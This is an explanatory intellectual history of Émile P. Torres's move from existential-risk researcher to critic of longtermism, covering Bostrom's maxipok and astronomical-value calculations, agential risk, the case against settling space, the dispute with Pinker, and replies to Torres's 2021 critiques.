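# How Émile P. Torres Moved from Existential-Risk Researcher to Critic of Longtermism

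## What did Torres argue as an existential-risk researcher?

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who spent about a decade studying threats to human survival, and who then identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist. From 2021 Torres became one of the best-known critics of longtermism. The early books and articles, published under the name Phil Torres, belong to a young field with its own terms, which are central to much of the later dispute.

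### Existential risk and the value of the future

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers in existential-risk studies catalogue such risks, ask why they matter and look for ways to reduce them. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) traced the field to a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie and noted that transhumanists led it once it became a formal discipline in the early 2000s. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death.

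That origin affects what counts as a catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) took "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever species it might become. Alongside extinction he listed "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. He added that permanently preventing any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". On this account, people could live much as they do now for another million years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

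Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Philosophers in the movement developed longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority; in strong versions, it is the top priority. The name "longtermism" came into use only around 2017, after much of Torres's early writing. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people makes the world better. A longtermist need not be a total utilitarian, but the field's most famous calculation counts lives as a total utilitarian would.

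Bostrom's most cautious version of it leaves out space travel and digital minds. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much is therefore worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

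or a hundred million lives in expectation.

Bostrom stated the moral premises behind the multiplication: a life has the same value whenever it occurs, value adds up (two similar lives are worth twice one), and a life not yet created counts as much as one that already exists. He offered these as a simplified version of one important class of theories and declined to argue for them. The result depends heavily on the last premise. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the same tiny reduction in risk is worth about 80 lives. The result also depends on humanity lasting the full billion years once it escapes the catastrophe, though a later disaster might still end it sooner.

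Bostrom used such figures to derive a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which was to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. He called it an aid to setting priorities, not an absolute rule, since there are other moral ends. Torres echoed the phrase in a podcast interview from about 2016, Gilliland and Ivanova's *Existential Risks to Humanity*, explaining that they studied both dangerous technologies and the people who might use them "so we can maximize the probability of an okay outcome". Torres later criticised the rule.

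### Religion, technology and *The End*

In an interview with INDY Week about *The End* (2016), Torres said they had an evangelical childhood surrounded by talk of the Rapture. They said they were later drawn to existential-risk studies because its warnings resembled the religious ones but had a basis in science.

Torres's first research programme linked religious belief to existential risk. In October 2015 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom co-founded, published Torres's essay *Phil Torres Establishes X-Risks Institute*, which announced the new institute. Torres cited a Pew Research Center forecast that more than 60 per cent of people would be Christian or Muslim by 2050. Meanwhile, Torres argued, biotechnology and nanotechnology would put the means of mass destruction within reach of small groups and eventually of individuals. Many sects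 had tried to bring on the end of the world by violence, and the next such sect might have the tools to succeed. Torres argued that belief could also do harm by making people complacent, and cited a US congressman who dismissed global warming because God had promised Noah no second flood.

Torres put the chance of "annihilation this century" at around 50 per cent and cited the astronomer Martin Rees as holding a similar view. But by Torres's own account to INDY Week a few months later, Rees's estimate concerned whether *civilisation* would survive the century, which is a much weaker claim than human extinction. Bostrom described 10 to 20 per cent as a fairly typical estimate of total existential risk over the century, and warned that all such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgment.

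Torres continued this theme in 2015, writing about apocalyptic terrorism and transhumanism for H+ Magazine. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, published in *Skeptic* magazine, Torres (2016) described terrorism as returning to religious causes after the nationalist and Marxist ones of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and expected new technology, population growth and global warming to strengthen the trend. An author's note for *Phil Torres* on the news site Truthout lists them as a contributing writer at the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit with which they later had a dispute.

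*The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* came out in February 2016. The fullest account of its contents is a reader's review on a geology blog, Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* (2019). Over 14 chapters, Torres surveys about a dozen secular dangers, including supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and then describes the end-times narratives of Christianity and Islam in detail. The reviewer found the chapters on religion the least engaging but thought them worthwhile because these narratives influence real people, such as American Christians who care about Israel and Islamic State fighters who cared about the small Syrian town of Dabiq. Torres also offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations in so large a universe. Perhaps each civilisation dies because it gains powerful new technology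 while still holding old beliefs. Other chapters discuss the idea that we live in a computer simulation and the possibility of "monsters", Torres's word for dangers that human minds could never grasp.

Torres proposed mainly technological remedies. They suggested to Gilliland and Ivanova that an agency might monitor nanotechnology, and doubted that education would be enough, since people's "cognitive hardware" leaves them open to delusion. Torres saw more promise in three larger options. Space colonies would keep any single disaster from reaching everyone. A friendly superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could guide humanity past dangers, though superintelligence was itself perhaps the greatest long-term threat. Transhumanist enhancement could make people wiser and more moral. "Perhaps it's the case that to survive we need to go extinct", Torres said, meaning that a more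 responsible posthuman species would replace ours. Torres granted that enhancement could backfire, since an enhanced Hitler would be horrific, and insisted that it must be voluntary.

Torres did not include slowing technology down on the list. They told Religion Dispatches, in *Aliens, Nanobots, & Microbes* (2016), that moratoria were "totally unfeasible", especially in the long run. In the same conversation, they recalled initially disliking transhumanism because it had "hints of religion in it". So Torres had reasoned their way into this position while already aware of some of the objections.

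### Agential risk

Torres's most original contribution in these years was the idea of agential risk, the risk posed by people or groups who would use powerful technology to cause a global catastrophe. Torres complained that existential-risk scholars had written at length about dangerous tools but hardly at all about who would want to use them. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016) sketched four types of agent in February, and *Agential Risks* extended the list to five in August.

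To show why agents matter, Torres compared two imaginary worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its species, but its inhabitants are almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warmongers. Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, though anyone who looked only at the technologies would judge X more dangerous. Torres argued that a technology does harm only when it is paired with an agent, and called this pairing an "agent-tool coupling".

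Torres next asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everybody had one. To intend extinction, an agent must want every other human dead and accept its own death. That rules out most states and most political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. An agent who wants to wreck civilisation permanently without killing everyone does not have to meet both conditions. Torres therefore split Bostrom's original 2002 definition into "extinction risks" and "stagnation risks" (permanent and severe losses in quality of life). Torres later suggested on an EA discussion forum, under the username philosophytorres, that the field standardise its terms this way.

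| Agent | Possible motive | Torres's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Malice, or goals that human beings happen to obstruct | A machine that turns human bodies into paperclips |
| Idiosyncratic actors | Private grievance | The Columbine killers; a Colorado man who demolished buildings with an armoured bulldozer |
| Ecoterrorists | Saving the biosphere from humans or from industry | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel; Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber |
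| Religious terrorists | Bringing on a prophesied end | Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack; Islamic State |
| Rogue states | Conquest and permanent tyranny | A North Korea that rules the world |

The other half of the scheme covered accidents. Torres thought that far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would ever cause one on purpose. Government laboratories already mishandle pathogens, so Torres expected millions of hobbyists with home laboratories to do worse. Even a friendly superintelligence might make mistakes, since humans are the most intelligent animals and have still caused climate change and mass extinction by accident. Torres classed those two crises as "context risks", which make nearly every other danger worse by raising the odds of war, terrorism and apocalyptic belief.

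The typology is easier to accept than the predictions Torres based on it. Torres argued that the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button, and said much the same of Lee and Kaczynski, but offered no way to tell how many such people there are. In a note, Torres conceded that the cases might look anecdotal, but replied that rare individuals are the ones to study once a single person can destroy the world. That is a fair reason to study them, but it doesn't provide the better estimates of total risk that Torres had cited in February as a reason for having the taxonomy.

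The stagnation category is also very broad. Torres defined the relevant agents as those with an ideology "incompatible with our species reaching a posthuman state", and therefore counted worldwide rule by Islamic law, or by Christians who want government based on the Bible, as a potential existential catastrophe. People can fear both regimes for reasons unrelated to posthumanity. Torres kept the framework after turning against longtermism. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) proposed combining it with the researcher Luke Kemp's notion of "Agents of Doom", which focuses on who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe.

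### *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*

Torres gathered this work into a 328-page textbook, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), which has a foreword by Rees and introduces students and new scholars to the whole field. According to Steven Umbrello's review in the journal *Futures*, *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2018), the book covers risks from supervolcanoes and asteroids to molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence, devotes a significant portion to agential risk, and includes a section on ways to reduce the dangers. Torres also returns to religious end-times narratives, which Torres wants risk scholars to know because of their influence on history.

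Torres kept the theory of agents from the 2016 papers with a small qualification, writing that an advanced technology's capacity for harm "can only be realized, under normal circumstances, by a complete agent-tool coupling". Umbrello stressed that this covers negligence as well as malice, and that Torres ranked the relation between agents and "weapons of total destruction" at least as high as other topics in the study of risk. He praised the section on remedies as succinct and comprehensive.

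Torres's central moral claim, according to the publisher's description of the book, is that avoiding an existential catastrophe "should be among our highest moral priorities". This is weaker than Bostrom's position that one can make a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction strictly above any other global public good. The phrase "among our highest" allows other priorities to rank equally, and the claim fits ordinary longtermism without requiring strong longtermism.

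Neither the publisher nor Umbrello ties the claim to a particular moral theory, and Torres's other statements from 2015 and 2016 suggest several grounds for it. The clearest is transhumanist hope. Torres told Gilliland and Ivanova that a catastrophe would prevent goods such as indefinite lifespans and an end to disease, and Umbrello found the word "posthuman" throughout the 2017 book, always in a transhumanist context. Torres also reasoned from expected value, telling INDY Week that a very small probability can still be a significant risk "if the consequences are massive". Some of their other arguments required neither transhumanism nor expected-value reasoning. In the X-Risks Institute essay, Torres warned of "unprecedented human suffering" even from a disaster that humanity survives, and they told Religion Dispatches that everything we value in civilisation depends on avoiding such a disaster.

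There is less evidence that Torres was a total utilitarian. Torres did speak warmly of colleagues who cared "about future lives", but people who aren't total utilitarians can care about them too. Torres also told Religion Dispatches that there are legitimate questions about whether it is right to bring into the world someone who will suffer and eventually die, even in the best world we can imagine. A convinced total utilitarian would answer that a happy life adds to total well-being. Torres seems to have shared the field's conclusion and its transhumanist picture of what was at stake, but never clearly accepted the premise about creating lives, on which Bostrom's hundred million depends.

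Umbrello praised the book almost without reservation. In the abstract of his review he called it "by far the most engaging and comprehensive volume on risk studies" for drawing new scholars into the field, and he admired its plain, active prose. His only complaint was about the word "posthuman". Transhumanists use it for enhanced successors to humanity, but in posthumanist theory it can mean nearly the opposite, a rejection of humanism. He thought an up-to-date textbook should handle such a loaded term more carefully. He did not examine the moral argument. His position also made him a sympathetic reader, since he worked at IEET, where Torres was an affiliate, though he noted that his views were not necessarily the institute's.

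## When did Torres's doubts begin?

Torres first criticised a central idea of existential-risk studies in 2017, when they argued that people who followed maxipok could cause a catastrophe. They went on defending the field in public for roughly two more years, usually by pointing to the enormous value the future might hold.

### Three papers from 2017

Torres announced three papers in *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members take a strong interest in the dangers of advanced AI. The post almost certainly dates from 2017, because a commenter mentions a paper from March of that year as a few months old.

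In the first paper, Torres argued that maxipok encourages us to settle space, and that doing so would lead to war and suffering on a vast scale. One commenter objected that maxipok is mostly about preventing extinction. Someone, apparently Torres, replied that the point of avoiding an existential catastrophe is to reach technological maturity, which would require colonising space. The first claim in this reply fits Bostrom's definition, but it is less clear whether maturity requires leaving the solar system.

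In the second paper, Torres extended the work on agential risk with a list of real people who had expressed a wish to kill everyone. Torres also discussed radical negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering and might therefore prefer a lifeless world. A commenter quoted one of the footnotes: "taken to its extreme, classical utilitarianism could also, arguably, engender an existential risk". The commenter thought the most likely danger was that a classical utilitarian might approve of killing everyone now alive to spread well-being beyond Earth. This might not count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, since intelligent life would continue and flourish. A footnote hedged with "arguably" is weak evidence of a change of mind, but it shows that Torres saw utilitarianism as a possible source of danger, whereas in the field's best-known calculation it was the reason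 danger matters.

The third paper points the other way. Torres argued that dangerous technology was spreading to so many people that states would lose the power to protect their citizens, and that the only escape was a "singleton", a single world authority, run by a superintelligence. A commenter replied that this exchanged known risks for unknown ones. Torres agreed, and said this made the control problem (ensuring that such a machine benefits humanity) all the more important. The paper was therefore "an argument for why MIRI's work matters" (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation). Torres still held this view when the paper came out as a book chapter, *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019). There Torres called the proposed authority a "supersingleton" and offered it as a new reason to work on the control problem.

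### The case against settling space

The journal *Futures* published Torres's argument about space in 2018. Its target was a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars, that a computer powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. That would allow

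10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds to run at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second.

Bostrom argued that a standard utilitarian should care most about whether colonisation eventually happens, not how soon. If settled space could support life for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total (10⁻⁹). Raising the chance of success by one millionth of a percentage point gains 10⁻⁸, enough to offset ten years of delay. So Bostrom could accept a long delay for the sake of safety. Torres wanted the delay itself, writing that "every second of delayed colonization" was "immensely desirable", in a passage that a blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

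Torres explained the reasoning to general readers in a 2018 Nautilus essay, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. Settlers on different planets would face different environments and evolve into different species, and technological changes to their bodies and brains would speed this up. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too. Some populations might eventually be unable to communicate with one another. They might even doubt that the others were conscious, and so feel no obligation towards them.

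Such populations would have little reason to trust one another. Torres borrowed the "security dilemma" from international relations: if I arm myself because I am unsure of you, you may see my weapons as a threat and arm yourself, even though we both want peace. Thomas Hobbes's solution was the Leviathan, a state with a monopoly on force, but a Leviathan has to respond in time. The planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light years away, which is close by cosmic standards. A call for help from there would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to arrive.

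Torres thought deterrence would fail as well. With perhaps billions of species around, a victim could not easily tell who had attacked, and so could not credibly threaten to retaliate. Defences also tend to lag behind weapons, and even a short lag leaves a civilisation exposed to a weapon that can destroy it. Anyone who feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first. Some scholars believe that democracies, or trading partners, rarely fight each other. Torres replied that nothing guarantees that space colonies will be democratic or trade with each other.

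Torres recommended replacing maxipok with "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They conceded in Nautilus that humanity must eventually leave Earth, because the sun will make it uninhabitable in about a billion years.

This is still a longtermist argument. Torres gave great weight to beings in the distant future and disagreed with Bostrom about whether their lives would go well. The argument also has the same Hobbesian premise as the paper on superintelligence, that only an authority with enough reach can keep the peace. Torres believed a friendly superintelligence could have that reach on Earth, but that nothing could have it across light years.

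### Replies to the space argument

The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* argues that the distances between space colonies weaken Torres's case. Hobbesian conflict arises when rivals compete for scarce resources, but colonies 200 light years apart might share no resources and have no reason to care what the others were doing. The post also argues that Torres relied on a series of steps that were each barely plausible. At most, his argument shows that we cannot rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

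The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković wrote a longer reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019). Torres's Nautilus article had cited his estimate of how many lives space could hold. Ćirković called Torres's paper the best of the arguments against colonisation "by a long shot" and thanked Torres for detailed comments on his draft, but he rejected nearly all of Torres's argument.

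Ćirković first argued that beings no longer subject to natural selection would also lose the aggression and territoriality it gave us. This does not really answer Torres, because the security dilemma requires only fear and uncertainty. His physical objections are stronger. Torres had written of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculated that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns would release, and would last at least ten million years. He also objected that Torres failed to distinguish between very different kinds of journey. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours and reach nearby stars in years or decades, delays he compared to those in ancient empires. Only settlement on a galactic scale would bring delays of millennia. So even if Torres is right about distant galaxies, the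 argument gives us little reason to avoid settling Mars.

Ćirković also argued that attackers would face enormous disadvantages and could exploit billions of undefended stars instead. That removes plunder as a motive, but not fear, which can lead to a pre-emptive strike. He was most troubled by the idea that diversity leads to war. If it does, he wrote, it will do so on Earth too, where enemies are much closer, and Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing diversity here by force. And if humanity stays on Earth, another intelligent species may take the galaxy and bring its wars to us. Torres had assumed in Nautilus that no such species exists.

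Ćirković said that he was not defending maxipok and thought the choice between maxipok and maximin was "something of a red herring". Some longtermists now reject maxipok. In January 2026 Forethought, a longtermist research institute, published *Beyond Existential Risk* by Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Guive Assadi. They argue that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense if likely futures are all either extremely good or nearly worthless, but they think there are many possibilities in between, depending on which values and institutions become permanent over the coming century.

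In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. The government is the better choice under maxipok, but doing without it has the higher expected value, since a 99 per cent chance of the full value is better than a certainty of 95 per cent. Torres's supersingleton was a response to much the same threat, so in 2019 Torres was closer to maxipok on this point than MacAskill and Assadi are now. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a temporary ban on settling space, so that nobody divides up its resources too soon. Torres gave similar advice in 2018, but MacAskill and Assadi give it as longtermists. Torres's attack on maxipok is therefore poor evidence that Torres had already left longtermism.

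### Defending the field against Steven Pinker

Torres still relied on maxipok's reasoning when they criticised the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had dismissed many fears about human extinction in a chapter of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Torres answered part of it almost sentence by sentence. In the first instalment, *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter*, they wrote that the future could contain immense value, a claim they had named the "astronomical value thesis" in their 2017 book. They argued that raising humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, even minutely, was therefore among the most important things anyone could do, and cited maxipok as the formal statement of this idea.

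Torres also wrote there of "trillions and trillions and trillions of humans living worthwhile lives" across the universe. In the Nautilus essay of July 2018, Torres had asked whether those lives would be worthwhile. The two positions are compatible, because a future can have great potential and still be likely to go badly, but they suggest different policies. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (Part 2), Torres said they had been drawn into the field by the amount of future value that a catastrophe would destroy and by how unprecedented the risks were.

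On 26 January 2019, Salon published a shorter and angrier version, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019). In it, Torres accused Pinker of taking quotations out of context and misrepresenting research. The most damaging example concerned Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the most prominent people warning that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. Pinker had listed him among experts who doubt that it does, and Russell told Torres by email that this was "an incorrect characterization".

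Pinker replied in an email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who published it three days after the Salon article in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker says that Russell also gave reasons for optimism, but so do many people who think a danger is real, so this does not make Russell a sceptic. Pinker has a better answer about the writer Eric Zencey, whom he had quoted on the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey complained to Torres about the missing context, but he also confirmed to Pinker that he had been warning against that seductiveness.

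Pinker had presented the debate as one between optimists and pessimists. Torres replied in Salon that many of the scholars most worried about extinction were "techno-utopians", who hoped our descendants would colonise the universe, reverse ageing and upload their minds to computers. Torres offered this as a defence of the field, because a future that good would be worth protecting. Pinker answered that the progress he cared about was protecting the Earth, eradicating diseases and reducing war. From 2021 Torres treated the same utopian hopes as a central fault of longtermism.

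Colleagues mostly took Torres's side in 2019. The mathematician Olle Häggström recommended the Salon essay as important in a blog post, *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019). Effective altruists discussing the longer critique in a forum thread, *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, were more reserved. One agreed that Pinker's chapter was extremely bad but disliked Torres's "sprawling scattergun approach". Torres was also still writing with leading figures in the field. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues' *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019) had 14 authors, including Torres, Häggström and two researchers from Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

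### A history in three waves

Torres's tone is different in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field written with SJ Beard, a researcher at Cambridge, where Torres was a visitor in 2019. It covers the field up to 2020 and divides its history into three waves. Transhumanists led the first, hoping for a technological utopia and drawing on total utilitarianism. The second grew out of effective altruism and longtermism. In the third, researchers study how global systems fail and borrow from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science.

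Beard and Torres describe the astronomical value of the future as a belief of the first wave. They point out that not even all utilitarians accept the premise about creating happy people, and quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "neutral about making happy people". They also find it "problematic" that transhumanists need the very technologies that create much of the danger. They praise the eloquence of the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to limit such technologies, an idea close to the moratoria that Torres had called unfeasible in 2016. They say that Rees's estimate, which Torres had cited in 2015 to support Torres's own, has little scientific value.

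Yet Torres does not break with the field in this chapter. Beard and Torres say that the waves did not replace one another and that their perspectives are complementary, and they hope the field will stay coherent as it diversifies. They also observe that many scholars moved between waves without necessarily noticing a strong change in their own thinking. Torres's own change is hard to date from the chapter because Torres wrote it with a colleague and it came out in an anthology four years after the period it covers.

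The texts fit a gradual change up to early 2019 and a much faster one afterwards. Until then, Torres had questioned maxipok, space settlement and, in a footnote, utilitarianism, but still argued in their own voice from the astronomical value of the future. By their 2021 mini-book, they were attacking that argument. The earlier doubts may have made this reversal easier, but MacAskill and Assadi's position shows that those doubts did not require it.

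## What did Torres argue against longtermism from 2021, and how did its defenders reply?

Torres criticized longtermism in a mini-book and two magazine essays in 2021, each harsher than the last. The mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, came out early in the year. Its title came from Bostrom, who had written that even the worst catastrophes in history, such as the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argued that longtermism had "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". When a reader on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, could not tell what Torres was attacking, Torres named the target as "Bostromism", the system of moral claims in Bostrom's work. At this stage Torres still wanted reform, and ended the book hoping to "help rehabilitate" longtermism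 and with it existential-risk studies.

In July Torres attacked longtermism again in an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres called it "an immensely dangerous ideology" and compared it to a secular religion. Besides Bostrom, Torres criticised Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* restated the case for reducing existential risk, Hilary Greaves, who had defended strong longtermism in a paper with MacAskill, and wealthy donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In an October essay for Aeon, Torres called longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, agreed that a potentially dangerous doctrine had almost captured the idea of long-term thinking just when the world needed such thinking most.

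Torres never stopped caring about the distant future. "Care about the long term", they advised in Current Affairs, "but don't be a longtermist". Torres held that people matter equally whenever they live, but denied that we lose anything when possible people never come to exist. Much of the dispute depends on that distinction.

### Utilitarianism and transhumanism

Torres argued that longtermism rests on total utilitarianism and transhumanism, and added space expansion to that list in Aeon. In Current Affairs, they imagined Greaves and MacAskill choosing between a button that would save a million living people and one that would very slightly raise the probability that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. The two options are equally valuable by Greaves and MacAskill's own figures, so Torres thought the pair would have to flip a coin.

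Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that later longtermists had rebuilt the view without his more unusual assumptions. Ord also appeals to conservatism, obligations to past generations and virtue ethics. Trillions of people could still live if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, so the argument does not require digital minds or space settlement. It also does not depend on tiny probabilities, since Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that good policies might reduce it by 1 to 10 per cent.

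Belfield also cited Ord's "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its future before altering human biology or settling much of space. If people then chose to remain human and stay on Earth, longtermists would not necessarily call that a catastrophe. This answers one of Torres's best examples. In *A Harmful Idea* (2022), Torres complained that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a nuclear war that starves nine billion people in the same category as 800 million years of good lives at roughly today's level of technology. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's potential, allows longtermists to treat the two differently. Torres called the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they had come across.

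Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, answered both magazine essays in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021). She wrote that neither she nor Bostrom was a utilitarian. She also asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth turned out to be sterile. Many people would grieve for the children they had wanted, but she thought there would be a further loss, because eventually nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres denied the further loss, arguing that nobody mourns "Jack", someone who could have been born twenty years ago but wasn't, and that Jack does not suffer from his own absence.

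Belfield and Balwit are right that a longtermist need not be a total utilitarian. But many longtermists give extinction special priority because they think the absence of possible future people would be a loss. Leaving out digital minds reduces the number of those people without showing that their absence would be a loss. One commenter on Balwit's post made much the same point. Others replied that a longtermist might instead try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, or to reduce future suffering. Torres's objection therefore applies only to longtermists who focus on preventing extinction because of the future lives that would be lost.

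There is a strong case for preventing extinction even without counting those future lives, and Torres could accept it. If Ord's one-in-six risk were entirely a risk of extinction, reducing it by a hundredth would save, in expectation, about 13 million of the eight billion people now alive.

### Could longtermism justify atrocities?

Torres borrows an example from Häggström in which the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, far fewer than the roughly 83 million people in Germany. If Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is used, the expected loss is ten billion. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might therefore destroy all of Germany.

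Häggström offered this as a warning. He pointed out that destroying Germany would probably raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million, but he doubted that world leaders could be trusted to see this. He concluded that some acts are wrong no matter how much future value is at stake.

Belfield replied that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the family of views on which acts are judged by their results. He found it an odd charge against people who give such priority to peace and disarmament. Balwit added that longtermists had themselves written papers on fanaticism, the problem of basing decisions on tiny chances of enormous value. Longtermist organisations also warn readers against causing harm for a good cause.

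These replies deal more with present longtermists than with Torres's main worry, which was what a powerful person might do with the theory. In *A Harmful Idea* Torres pointed to Elon Musk's interest in longtermism and to the $46.1 billion that donors had committed to effective altruist causes. The Germany example also shows that astronomical numbers strengthen the old objection, since a consequentialist who counted only living people would judge the attack far worse than not attacking. Longtermists need either a firm rule like Häggström's or a good reason to distrust such calculations. But Torres did not show that the danger is likely. One reader of the mini-book asked for the probability that longtermist ideas would help justify the killing of a million or more people within a century, and Torres offered no such estimate in Current Affairs.

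Torres also objected to Bostrom's willingness to consider global surveillance to stop anyone from misusing advanced technology. Belfield opposed such surveillance too. He thought Bostrom had the wrong threat in mind, because most existential risks come from states and large companies, not individuals or small groups. Belfield's argument counts equally against Torres's earlier work on agential risk and the supersingleton.

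### Past disasters and climate change

In Current Affairs, Torres argued that longtermists make enormous disasters look trivial by comparing them with as many as 10⁵⁸ future lives. Bostrom had described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit objected that in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should simply regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replied that those words do "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thinking, whereas maxipok influences it a great deal.

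A reader of the mini-book pointed out that a small thing can still matter when something else is bigger. But money and attention are scarce, and Bostrom had warned altruists not to "fritter" theirs away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, called this "harsh language". He later credited Torres with pointing out that a longtermist view of current problems "can shrink those problems to almost nothing".

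Climate change was Torres's main example. Ord gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, compared with one in ten for AI. Torres thought a moral theory must be deeply flawed if it gives climate change a low priority unless warming runs out of control.

Balwit replied that Torres had confused caring about climate change with calling it an existential risk. Someone who calls one crime a genocide and another a murder does not condone murder. She wrote that longtermists disagree about whether warming could end civilisation but agree that it is terrible. She explained that they spend more on other problems because philanthropists were already giving between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. Longtermists were asking where extra money would do the most good, not how society should divide its whole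 budget.

Torres protested that they had never accused longtermists of not caring at all. That is correct, since Torres had argued in Current Affairs in 2021 that longtermism gives people a "moral excuse" to minimise disasters. But Torres went too far in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, claiming that nobody could read the longtermist literature from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, "without coming away with a rosy picture of the climate crisis". A critic replied by quoting 80,000 Hours, which had warned that climate change could "destabilise society, destroy ecosystems, put millions into poverty" and make other existential threats worse.

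Balwit's point about spending is a good reason for donors to look beyond climate change, whatever they think about the distant future. But it does not address Torres's objection of principle, which would still apply if every cause were equally well funded.

### Saving lives in rich countries

Torres's most inflammatory charge concerned a passage in the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis about how saving a life today affects the distant future. Beckstead wrote that rich countries produce more innovation and that their workers are more productive. It therefore seemed plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

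Torres had already called this passage "overtly white-supremacist" in a 2020 paper, which EA Forum readers discussed in *Is existential risk a useless category?*. Torres used the term for systems that reinforce white power, whether or not anyone involved is consciously racist. In Current Affairs, Torres was slightly more guarded, writing that critics "might suggest" that longtermism supports white supremacy in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense.

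Several readers found the definition too broad. One asked why it did not apply to the public health service of any rich country, which treats its own citizens with money that could have helped poorer people elsewhere. Belfield replied that when longtermists fund work in rich countries, they do so for the sake of future generations, who have no vote or voice. He thought it ironic to accuse such a movement of white supremacy.

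Balwit stressed the words "other things being equal" and argued that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Beckstead had also given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. Torres answered that they were criticising an idea, not Beckstead's conduct, and that a theory that tells us to kill babies has gone seriously wrong even if we always have some practical reason not to.

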